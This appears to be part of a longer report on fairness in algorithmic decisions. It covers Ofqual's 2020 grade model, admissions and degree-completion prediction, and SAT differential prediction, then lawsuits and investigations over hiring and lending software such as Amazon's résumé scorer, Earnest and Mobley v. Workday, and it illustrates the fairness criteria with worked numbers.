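Independent schools gained most, and small classes are disproportionately common there. Colleges, which often teach large classes, gained almost nothing. Ofqual pointed out that changes vary between types of school every year, but the spread was much wider in 2020 than in 2019, when all five types moved in the same direction, by between 1.1 and 1.9 points.

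The second dispute concerned poorer students. In *Annex Q* (2020), Ofqual divided students into three equal groups by a measure of neighbourhood deprivation and compared the teachers' grades with the calculated ones.

| | Teachers' grades | Calculated grades | Cut in points | Cut as a share of teachers' grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C or above, poorest third | 85.0% | 74.6% | 10.4 | 12% |
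| C or above, richest third | 89.3% | 81.0% | 8.3 | 9% |
| A or above, poorest third | 31.4% | 21.0% | 10.4 | 33% |
| A or above, richest third | 39.7% | 28.3% | 11.4 | 29% |

As Ofqual observed, the richer group lost more percentage points at the top grades and the poorer group lost more lower down. As a share of the grades teachers submitted, however, the poorer group lost more at both levels.

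Neither calculation shows whether the model was unfair, because teachers may have graded poorer students more generously, a tendency found in research that Ofqual cited. Compared with the 2019 exams, the share of students with a C or above rose by 2 percentage points in the poorest third and 0.7 in the richest third. The model cut poorer students' grades most relative to their teachers' assessments, but slightly narrowed the gap between rich and poor relative to the 2019 exams.

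#### The equality analysis

Ofqual's researchers published a fuller analysis, *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (Lee, Stringer and Zanini, 2020), after the grades had been withdrawn. It compared grade gaps between groups in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019. The main A-level data covered about 470,000 entries a year in 30 subjects.

| Share of entries with A or above | 2019 exams | Calculated grades | Final grades |
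| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Female students | 25.5% | 26.5% | 38.9% |
| Male students | 23.4% | 23.7% | 33.9% |
| White students | 24.7% | 25.5% | 37.4% |
| Black students | 16.4% | 17.7% | 27.8% |

The final grades are those students kept after the government changed its policy. Black students' rate was 0.66 times white students' in 2019, 0.69 times under the calculated grades and 0.74 times under the final grades. Lee and colleagues found no evidence of systematic bias against any group in either set of grades. When they held earlier results and other characteristics constant, they found that male students' previous advantage at A-level disappeared in 2020.

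Comparison with earlier years is a suitable test for a scheme meant to reproduce exam results, but it could hardly have detected what critics mainly complained about. A model that gives each school roughly its past grades will preserve the gaps between groups almost automatically, because the mix of students in a school changes slowly. Suppose the model grades an outstanding student at a school with weak results too low, and an average student at another school too high. If both students are Black, the errors cancel out in the figures for Black students.

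Missing data further weakened the analysis. Independent schools accounted for 34% of the A-level entries with no ethnicity on record, and sixth-form colleges for 44%. The 2020 changes were among the largest at independent schools and among the smallest at sixth-form colleges, but the share of top grades in the "unknown" group as a whole rose by 0.6 percentage points, which looks unremarkable. Lee and colleagues reply that similar shares of data were missing every year, so changes over time are still meaningful. That is reasonable for the groups on record, but it can't show differences within the unknown group.

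#### Which criteria the grades broke

The calculated grades failed demographic parity, as exam grades had every year. Nobody can check equalized odds or calibration directly, because the students never sat the exams. The nearest substitute is a test of the model on 2019 GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. In English language and mathematics, a school's mix of students by sex, ethnicity, poverty and special needs explained no more than 3% of the variation in the model's errors. This suggests that errors were not concentrated in schools serving one group, but it cannot show how errors affected individuals within a school.

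The grades almost certainly violated equal opportunity between large and small classes. Suppose 100 students in each kind of class take a subject, and 20 of each 100 would have earned an A. In the small classes, teachers award 30 A grades, including one to each of the 20 students who would have earned it. In the large classes, the model awards 20 A grades, but only 14 go to students who would have earned them.

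| | Small classes | Large classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deserving students who get an A | 20 of 20 (100%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| A grades that are deserved | 20 of 30 (67%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

Predictive parity nearly holds in this invented example, so a university would have no strong reason to distrust an A from a small class. But six deserving students in the large classes lose their A, compared with none in the small classes.

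### Why the government withdrew the grades

Scotland issued its results on 4 August 2020 after lowering 124,564 teacher estimates by one grade, and reversed the decision a week later. The UK government then offered students in England the right to appeal using their mock exam results. A-level students received their calculated grades on 13 August. *Data isn't neutral and neither are decision algorithms* (Bush, Lyons and Miller, 2020) describes students chanting against "the algorithm" in the streets.

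On 17 August Ofqual announced that each student would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade. It attributed the change to a lack of public confidence, not to a finding of bias. According to Lee and colleagues, the two main objections were to the use of a school's history to grade strong students at weaker schools and to the treatment of small classes. These objections did not concern race or sex, and an impact ratio would not have detected either problem.

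The new rule removed every downgrade, but it kept the model's upgrades and the differences between cautious and generous teachers. A student whose teachers had tried to predict realistically could now lose out to one whose teachers had assumed a good exam day.

### GRADE: doctoral admissions in Texas

Starting in 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE to help review doctoral applicants. Its developers, Waters and Miikkulainen, described it in *GRADE: Machine-Learning Support for Graduate Admissions* (2014). They trained a logistic regression on past applications to predict the chance that the admissions committee would admit each applicant. Reviewers saw the score and could spend less time on applicants near the top or bottom. The department needed 71% fewer full reviews, and the developers estimated that reviewing took at least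 74% less time.

Like the St George's program, GRADE was built to match a committee's past choices, but it did not use race or sex as an input. Its inputs included grades, test scores, the applicant's previous university and words in the letters of recommendation. The words "best" and "research" in a letter counted towards admission, while "good" and "class" counted towards rejection. If referees tend to describe women and men differently, the predictions of a model like this can reflect that difference even though sex is not an input.

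The AI Incident Database's *automated admissions screening systems* page lists GRADE because it reportedly reduced the review of lower-scoring applicants. The department stopped using it in 2020, saying it had become too difficult to maintain. The developers reported GRADE's agreement with the committee and the time it saved, but not selection rates by race or sex, or whether low-scoring applicants would have completed a doctorate. The evidence therefore does not establish that GRADE broke any group criterion. It would probably have passed a test that changed only the applicant's stated race.

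### Predicting who will finish a degree

Research datasets make it possible to answer some of the questions that remained open after GRADE. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) trained four kinds of model to predict whether a student would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing high school. They used a national sample of 15,244 US students who were in tenth grade in 2002.

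| Group | Would earn a degree, predicted to fail | Would not earn one, predicted to succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Asian | 6% | 73% |

The predictions clearly violate equalized odds. Black students who would have graduated were about one and a half times as likely as their white counterparts to be wrongly predicted not to graduate, and white students who would not graduate were usually predicted to graduate. The bias-reduction methods the researchers tried, such as giving some students' records more weight in training, generally did not eliminate the gaps.

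A calibrated score with a single cut-off could produce the same pattern, as in the earlier lending example with scores of 0.2 to 0.8, so the error rates alone don't show that the models underestimated Black students.

The harm from these errors depends on how a college uses the prediction. In admissions, a false prediction of failure denies a capable applicant a place. If the college uses the model to assign extra tutoring, the same error gives a Black student unneeded help, while most of the white students who will drop out are not identified. The sample is old and national, so the figures for a college's own applicants could be quite different.

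### Do admission tests predict equally well for everyone?

Psychologists have tested calibration in admissions for decades under the name "differential prediction". They fit one line that predicts college grades from test scores for all students, then check whether a group's actual grades fall above or below it. Mattern, Patterson and colleagues (2008) did this for the SAT, the main US admission test, with over 150,000 students at 110 colleges. The predicted first-year grades tended to be too low for women and too high for Black and Hispanic students.

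Overprediction means that Black students earned somewhat lower grades than white students with the same score. On this measure the test doesn't understate how Black students will do at college, but their average scores are lower, so a strict cut-off would reject a larger share of them. Underprediction puts women at a disadvantage, because on average they earn higher grades than men with the same score.

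Some overprediction would appear even with an unbiased test, because every test score contains luck. Suppose 90% of the variation in scores reflects real ability and the rest is chance. The best estimate of a person's ability is then

group average + 0.9 × (score − group average)

For someone who scores 1200, the estimate is 1190 if their group's average is 1100, and 1180 if it is 1000. Luck is slightly more likely to have raised the score of someone from the group with the lower average. A single prediction line for both groups doesn't account for this, so it overpredicts for that group.

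Selective labels limit these studies, and first-year grades are also an imperfect outcome measure. Women and men choose different courses, some with stricter marking, and a hostile or badly supported first year can lower capable students' grades.

Friedman, Sacerdote and Tine (2024), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, found that students with an SAT score of 1600 had first-year grade averages 0.43 points higher than similar students with 1200. Having a high school grade average of 4.0 rather than 3.2 predicted a difference of less than 0.1 points. Students from richer and poorer backgrounds with the same test scores did about equally well, which is evidence that the scores are calibrated across backgrounds. These findings apply only to a few very selective colleges, where school grades can't distinguish students well because nearly everyone has excellent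 ones.

### Simulations of removing or replacing tests

If a test predicts well but has large gaps in average scores between groups, dropping it has two opposing effects, and which one is larger depends on the college. Garg, Li and Monachou (2021) describe both in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*. More people can apply, including those who could not take the test. But the college loses information, and this hurts most when its other evidence about a group is poor, for instance because it knows little about the schools they attended. A strong student from an unfamiliar school may need the test score to stand out.

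*Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests in College Admissions* (2023) tested a model trained on past admission decisions, using 13,248 applications to a selective US institution. The model was better than a rule based on SAT scores at identifying the applicants the college would go on to admit, and the group it chose matched the demographic make-up of the last admitted class. But because the model learned from the committee's decisions, as the St George's program did, that match is reassuring only if the committee chose the last class fairly.

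A follow-up, *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit* (2024), removed race from such a ranking model to simulate the effect of the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on admissions. The top-ranked group became less diverse, with no meaningful gain in academic merit. When the model was retrained many times on different samples of the data, at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20% under any policy tested. Many applicants' places near the top therefore depended partly on which records were used to train the model.

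All these simulations hold applicants' behaviour fixed, but a change in policy would alter who applies and how they prepare. The Danish simulations of degree completion come closer to testing merit than models that predict a committee's decisions, because they used records of how admitted students fared. Selective labels limit them too.

### AI in admissions offices now

Virginia Tech's essay scorer, which works alongside a human reader, is the clearest current example of AI scoring in admissions. The Associated Press reported on other uses of AI in admissions in December 2025. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill had used AI to assess the grammar and style of essays. Georgia Tech was introducing a tool to review transfer students' transcripts, and Stony Brook University used AI to summarize essays and letters of recommendation. At Caltech, an AI voice interviewed applicants about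 research projects they had submitted, and staff reviewed the recordings.

Only some of these tools produce a score that an auditor could compare across groups. A summary is harder to test because the harm would come from what it leaves out. An auditor could submit the same essay under different names, compare the summaries, and check whether the differences change an admissions officer's rating.

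No independent audit of any of these tools appears to be public, and the evidence on admissions is thinner than for hiring or lending. No US law requires universities to publish impact ratios the way New York City requires employers to, and applicants can't sue under Title VI over unintended disparities. Student privacy law makes colleges cautious about sharing records. Many colleges also build or adapt their own tools, so no single company holds millions of comparable applications the way pymetrics did. A college that adopts an essay scorer this year will also wait at least four years to learn which admitted students graduate.

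## Lawsuits, investigations and company disclosures

Lawsuits and official investigations can uncover evidence that scores don't contain, such as a hidden rule in the software or messages between loan officers. But many cases settle without a ruling on whether anyone broke the law. None of the companies in the seven cases below has admitted discrimination, and no court has found that any of them discriminated.

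| Case | People said to be harmed | Public evidence on the size of the harm | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon's résumé scorer | Women | None | Amazon dropped the tool |
| iTutorGroup's application software | Women aged 55 or over, men aged 60 or over | More than 200 rejected applicants, according to the EEOC | Settled in 2023, allegations denied |
| Earnest's student loan models | Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants | None | Settled in 2025, allegations denied |
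| Apple Card credit decisions | Women | Similar results for men and women with similar credit records | Regulator found no violation in 2021 |
| Workday's screening features | Applicants over 40, Black applicants, women and disabled people | No finding by a court | In court |
| Intuit's video interview, run on HireVue | A Deaf Indigenous woman | One rejected applicant | Complaint to two agencies, allegations denied |
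| Eightfold's applicant scores | Applicants scored without their knowledge | The claim concerns disclosure, not a gap between groups | In court |

### Amazon's abandoned résumé scorer

Almost everything the public knows about Amazon's recruiting tool comes from five anonymous people who spoke to Reuters for *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018). In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software that rated applicants from one to five stars. It learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the team had noticed that the software was biased against women applying for technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges.

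Engineers made the software ignore those terms, but they could not rule out that it would use others. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. The software often recommended unqualified people as well. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

According to the sources, recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had seen the recommendations. The story is detailed enough to be good evidence that a model trained on past résumés can learn to penalize signs that an applicant is a woman. But nobody outside Amazon has the scores, so outsiders cannot calculate an impact ratio or tell whether any woman lost an interview because of the tool.

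### iTutorGroup's age limits

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. In 2022 the EEOC sued the company, alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant over 55 applied with her real date of birth and got a rejection. When she sent an otherwise identical application with a more recent date of birth, the company offered her an interview. Like Collier's test at St George's, this was a correspondence audit with a single applicant.

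A rule like this is clearly disparate treatment, so objecting to it doesn't require a fairness criterion. A routine audit of selection rates might miss it. Suppose 1,000 people aged 40 or over apply, and 100 of them are above the age limit. The software rejects those 100 because of their age, then passes half of the other 900 and half of the applicants under 40. The selection rates are 45% for the older group and 50% for the younger one, giving an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule.

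iTutorGroup agreed in August 2023 to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants, without admitting the allegations. The EEOC put their number at more than 200, which works out at less than $1,830 each. News reports often described the case as the agency's first settlement over AI hiring bias, but software needs no AI to compare a date of birth with a limit.

### Earnest's loan models and automatic refusals

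Earnest, which makes and refinances private student loans, agreed in July 2025 to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), describes the harm as a risk to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen borrowers. The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which contains the full terms, also records that Earnest denied breaking any law.

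#### A school's default rate

Earnest's first refinancing model was a scorecard. Staff chose inputs they thought would predict default and decided how much weight each should get. Until September 2017, one input was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. The attorney general alleged that this input penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, affecting both approvals and loan terms.

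Everyone who attended the same college is assigned the same default rate, whatever their own finances. The figure also includes students who dropped out, so it may poorly predict how a graduate with a steady job will repay.

The settlement contains no approval rates, and a large difference in who loses points can produce a fairly small difference in approvals. Suppose 20% of group A and 50% of group B attended colleges with high default rates, and Earnest would approve 70% of each group without the input. Suppose also that the input leads Earnest to reject one in five of the applicants from those colleges whom it would otherwise approve. Group B's members are two and a half times as likely to lose points, but the approval rates are 67% for A and 63% for B, an impact ratio of 0.94. The real gap could have been larger or smaller.

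The default rate may also have helped Earnest predict who would repay. The attorney general did not claim otherwise, but alleged that the company had no firm procedure for checking whether its inputs predicted repayment. Earnest had to stop using both the default rate and a separate ranking of schools, whereas Upstart kept its information about colleges and adjusted it for minority-serving institutions.

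#### Rules and people around the model

Until June 2023, Earnest automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders. It did so before they could complete a full application and without assessing whether they could repay. The attorney general alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin.

Employees could also change the model's recommendations until 2018, despite a written policy that required senior approval for exceptions. An underwriter could, for instance, give a better rate to someone with a job at a top law firm. Earnest had no system for recording its employees' reasons for these changes, and internal messages included discussions of individual underwriters' biases. The company later designed a model for new student loans partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions, so any unfairness in those decisions could have carried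 over into the new model, as it did at St George's.

Some rejected applicants received the wrong explanation. Employees had to choose reasons from a menu that sometimes left out educational inputs, even when these had lowered the applicant's score. If the true reason was missing, they picked another, so an applicant might have tried to fix a problem that had nothing to do with the rejection.

#### The testing Earnest must now do

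The attorney general alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest must now test its models and automatic refusal rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must also keep each application's inputs, prediction, decision and price, and each loan's repayment history.

These records would let an auditor calculate approval rates and check calibration among approved borrowers. But the required records don't include race or sex, so the auditor would probably have to estimate them. The settlement doesn't specify a fairness criterion, set a minimum impact ratio or expressly require a search for less discriminatory models. Earnest must send the attorney general an initial report and annual reports for three years, but the terms don't require it to publish them.

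The allegations about the school default rate were based partly on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which the federal credit regulator no longer interprets as covering unintentional discriminatory effects. They were also based on Massachusetts consumer protection law, so a state could still bring a similar case.

### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak described a similar gap. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state.

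In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department said it found no evidence of intentional discrimination or disparate impact against women. Men and women with similar credit records generally had similar results. Spouses who share finances can still have quite different credit records, for example if one has mainly used cards in the other's name. The department also criticized customer service and the lack of clear explanations, which had made the decisions look more suspicious.

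The inquiry is much better evidence than a few couples' credit limits. But because it compared similar applicants, it can, like a correspondence audit, miss a gap between women and men overall. Such a gap could arise if fewer women than men had long credit histories.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that more than 11,500 organizations use to manage staff and recruitment. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and got none of them.

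Whether 100 rejections are strong evidence of discrimination depends on how likely each application was to succeed. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports figures that the plaintiffs attribute to a Workday witness. In 2024 people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday, and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance and the decisions were independent, someone who applied 100 times would have a one-in-2,700 chance of getting no offer. If each application had a 1% chance, as it might for competitive jobs, the chance of getting no offer would be 37%. The plaintiffs therefore need evidence about groups of applicants, not just their own rejections.

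#### How a software vendor could be liable

US employment discrimination laws mainly cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's original complaint but let him amend it. Judge Rita Lin then allowed part of the amended complaint to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

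Lin rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers in the sense the law requires. But the laws also define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains that Lin thought Workday could be an agent because employers had allegedly handed it their traditional job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview. She contrasted this with software that mechanically applies criteria the employer has set. One piece of evidence was a rejection email that Mobley received shortly before two in the morning, according to O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?*.

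Lin reasoned partly that the law would otherwise have a gap. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* describes her hypothetical example of software that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges without the employer's knowledge. The employer would have no intent to discriminate, so if the developer could not be liable either, applicants might have no one to sue for intentional discrimination.

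The judge dismissed the claims that Workday itself discriminated intentionally. According to Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the alleged facts did not show intent, and awareness of a bad effect would not be enough to prove it. The case therefore depends on disparate impact and on whether Workday did the work that Mobley says employers delegated to it. At this stage, the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

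#### The age collective

On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let Mobley invite other applicants to join his age discrimination claim against Workday. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who had applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were denied employment recommendations. The standard for preliminary certification was low because the only immediate effect was to notify potential members. Workday could ask Lin to reconsider once both sides had gathered evidence.

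Workday argued that the group had no members because its software doesn't recommend anyone. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that compares an application with the job advertisement and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools incorporated pymetrics assessments. Workday said that this part of its system only connects employers to other companies' products.

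Lin reasoned that the question of whether the recommendation system disadvantages people over 40 has the same answer for every member. The pymetrics records give some reason to doubt this, because models from that one vendor showed adverse impact for some positions and not for others. The effects of Workday's features could also vary between jobs. If they do, a single impact ratio for all employers could be as misleading as the pooled ratios in New York's published audits.

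The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) ordered Workday to list the employers that had switched on its AI features, so that the court could decide whom to notify. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, and more than 15,000 did.

The EEOC supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance on hiring algorithms that it later deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports. The federal government's retreat from disparate impact does not end the case, because private plaintiffs brought it.

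#### What the 2026 rulings decided

On 6 March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts have ruled in other cases that applicants can't bring such claims (HR Dive, 2026). A higher court could therefore end the federal age claim even if the plaintiffs prove a large disparity.

Lin also dismissed some claims in March but let the plaintiffs amend them. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes her 22 June ruling on the revised complaint.

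| Claim | Ruling in June 2026 | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims under California's employment discrimination law | Allowed | Workday allegedly designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters |
| Jill Hughes's disability claim | Allowed | Her new allegations fell within the permission to amend |
| FaithLinh Rowe's claim of race discrimination as an Asian American | Dismissed | The plaintiffs had no permission to add it |
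| Claim that Workday is liable as an employer for screening its own job applicants | Struck out | The plaintiffs had no permission to add it |

The California ruling could matter most for other vendors. Under California law, Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring decisions, whether or not the employer is also liable. The law can apply even if the applicant lives outside California.

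Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that hiring software can infer poor health from medical leave or gaps in employment. In March Lin had found no facts in the complaint to support Hughes's claim. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, doubted that screening software could detect cancer or asthma. But a tool that penalizes gaps in a work history could disadvantage people who have been ill even if it doesn't identify their illnesses. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, Workday argued in June only that Hughes lacked permission to add the new allegations, not that they were too weak.

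#### Bias tests and applicant data

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025) have had trouble getting the records they need to measure a disparity. They asked for the group membership data that Workday had used to test its models for bias. Workday replied that no such data existed, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this.

On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data private. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and the tests were meant to help them give legal advice. Beeler held that Workday's public statements that it tests for bias did not oblige it to reveal the data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) advises companies to run such tests under the direction of lawyers so that they can claim the same protection.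 If companies follow that advice, outsiders will know that more tools have been tested but won't know the results.

Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records. Under Workday's contracts, the customers own this information (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Yet some organizations the plaintiffs asked for records referred them to Workday.

Beeler ordered Workday to provide reports on its own workforce because the company hires with the same tools. The reports could show what Workday knew about demographic disparities, though they cover employees, not applicants.

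#### Workday's attempt to break up the case

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them represent much larger groups of applicants in claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked her to break up the existing age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's filings.

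Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the lawsuit. It says 112 of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on one of the disputed features, while nearly 500 had not. The three features also differ. Spotlight rates how well an application fits a job, and Fetch finds past applicants for new openings. Workday says two companies built these features and the third, Candidate Skills Match, and trained them on different data.

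Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report being rejected or hearing nothing whether or not the employer used the features. This is weak evidence that the features make no difference. People joined the case because they had been unsuccessful, so their outcomes would look similar even if the software had greatly increased rejections.

A useful comparison would include successful applicants. Suppose a group of employers advances 20% of younger applicants and 16% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.80. After they switch on a feature, the rates are 20% and 12%, a ratio of 0.60. If the ratio stays at 0.80 over the same period at similar employers that never use the feature, the feature probably caused the drop.

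The plaintiffs don't appear to have the data for such a comparison. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records they obtained contain no ages, and offered no opinion on whether the software caused rejections. The plaintiffs could estimate ages from graduation dates where applicants gave them, but some older applicants leave those dates out.

Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, and her decision would not show that the software is fair. No court has yet found that any of Workday's tools discriminate.

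### Complaints about a video interview and undisclosed scores

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups filed a complaint against Intuit and HireVue with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency. They acted for a Deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion. The application included a video interview on HireVue's platform. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for a human captioner, then rejected her and sent feedback advising her to practise "active listening".

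The complaint alleges that automated speech recognition works worse for Deaf speakers and for people who speak some non-white dialects. Intuit and HireVue denied the allegations, and HireVue said Intuit had not used HireVue's AI scoring in this interview. If that is right, a biased score can't explain the rejection, but Intuit might still have had a duty to provide a captioner.

An audit of selection rates would probably not settle a case like this, because few employers have enough Deaf applicants to compare. New York City's required audits cover only race and sex. An auditor could instead have Deaf and hearing people record the same answers, then count the errors in the software's transcripts. If the software gets 20% of a Deaf speaker's words wrong and 5% of a hearing speaker's, an employer has reason not to score those transcripts, even without knowing how the errors affect selection.

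The lawsuit against Eightfold AI concerns secrecy more than discrimination. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, say the company profiled and scored applicants without adequate disclosure (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). According to HR Dive, Eightfold allegedly also drew on unverified outside sources and ranked people by their "likelihood of success".

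The plaintiffs rely on consumer-reporting law, which gives people rights to see and dispute reports that companies compile about them. They don't have to prove that the scores favoured one group over another. If they win, applicants could get information that would help them find a wrong job title or an irrelevant input, and perhaps gather evidence for a discrimination claim. A victory wouldn't settle whether the scores have a disparate impact, because even a perfectly accurate report could produce one.

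### What legal cases add, and which cases reach the public

Investigators can examine the whole path from application to decision, whereas an auditor may receive only the records of people the model scored. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and a rule like Earnest's green-card requirement removes 300 people from group B before the model scores them. If the model then approves 70% of the applicants it scores in each group, an audit of the model gives an impact ratio of 1. But the lender has approved 700 people from group A and 490 from group B, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.70.

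Legal cases can also show whether a company followed its own rules, which a comparison of approval rates cannot reveal. Earnest required its compliance officer to receive written confirmation that each new lending criterion met its fair lending policy. According to the attorney general, the officer never received any.

Public cases are a poor guide to how often each kind of problem occurs. Applicants can spot an age limit by changing the date of birth on an application, but they can't see a slight disadvantage spread over thousands of decisions. Suppose 100 hiring tools disadvantage a group, ten through an explicit rule and 90 through the combined effect of ordinary inputs. If applicants discover and sue over five of the explicit rules and only one of the other problems, explicit rules will account for five of the six lawsuits, though only a tenth of the tools use them.

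Well-known companies also attract more attention. A complaint about Apple Card from a developer with a large following led to a state investigation within days, while someone rejected by a small lender may never learn that software was involved in the decision. Settlements also prevent some of the most useful evidence from emerging, because they usually end the case before a court has tested the statistics.

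The EEOC's decision to stop investigating disparate impact complaints will probably make cases about explicit rules an even larger share of the public record. The agency can still sue an employer whose software contains an age limit. But applicants who suspect that an ordinary-looking score disadvantages their group will more often have to find their own lawyers and experts, and obtain the kind of data that Mobley's side is still trying to get.
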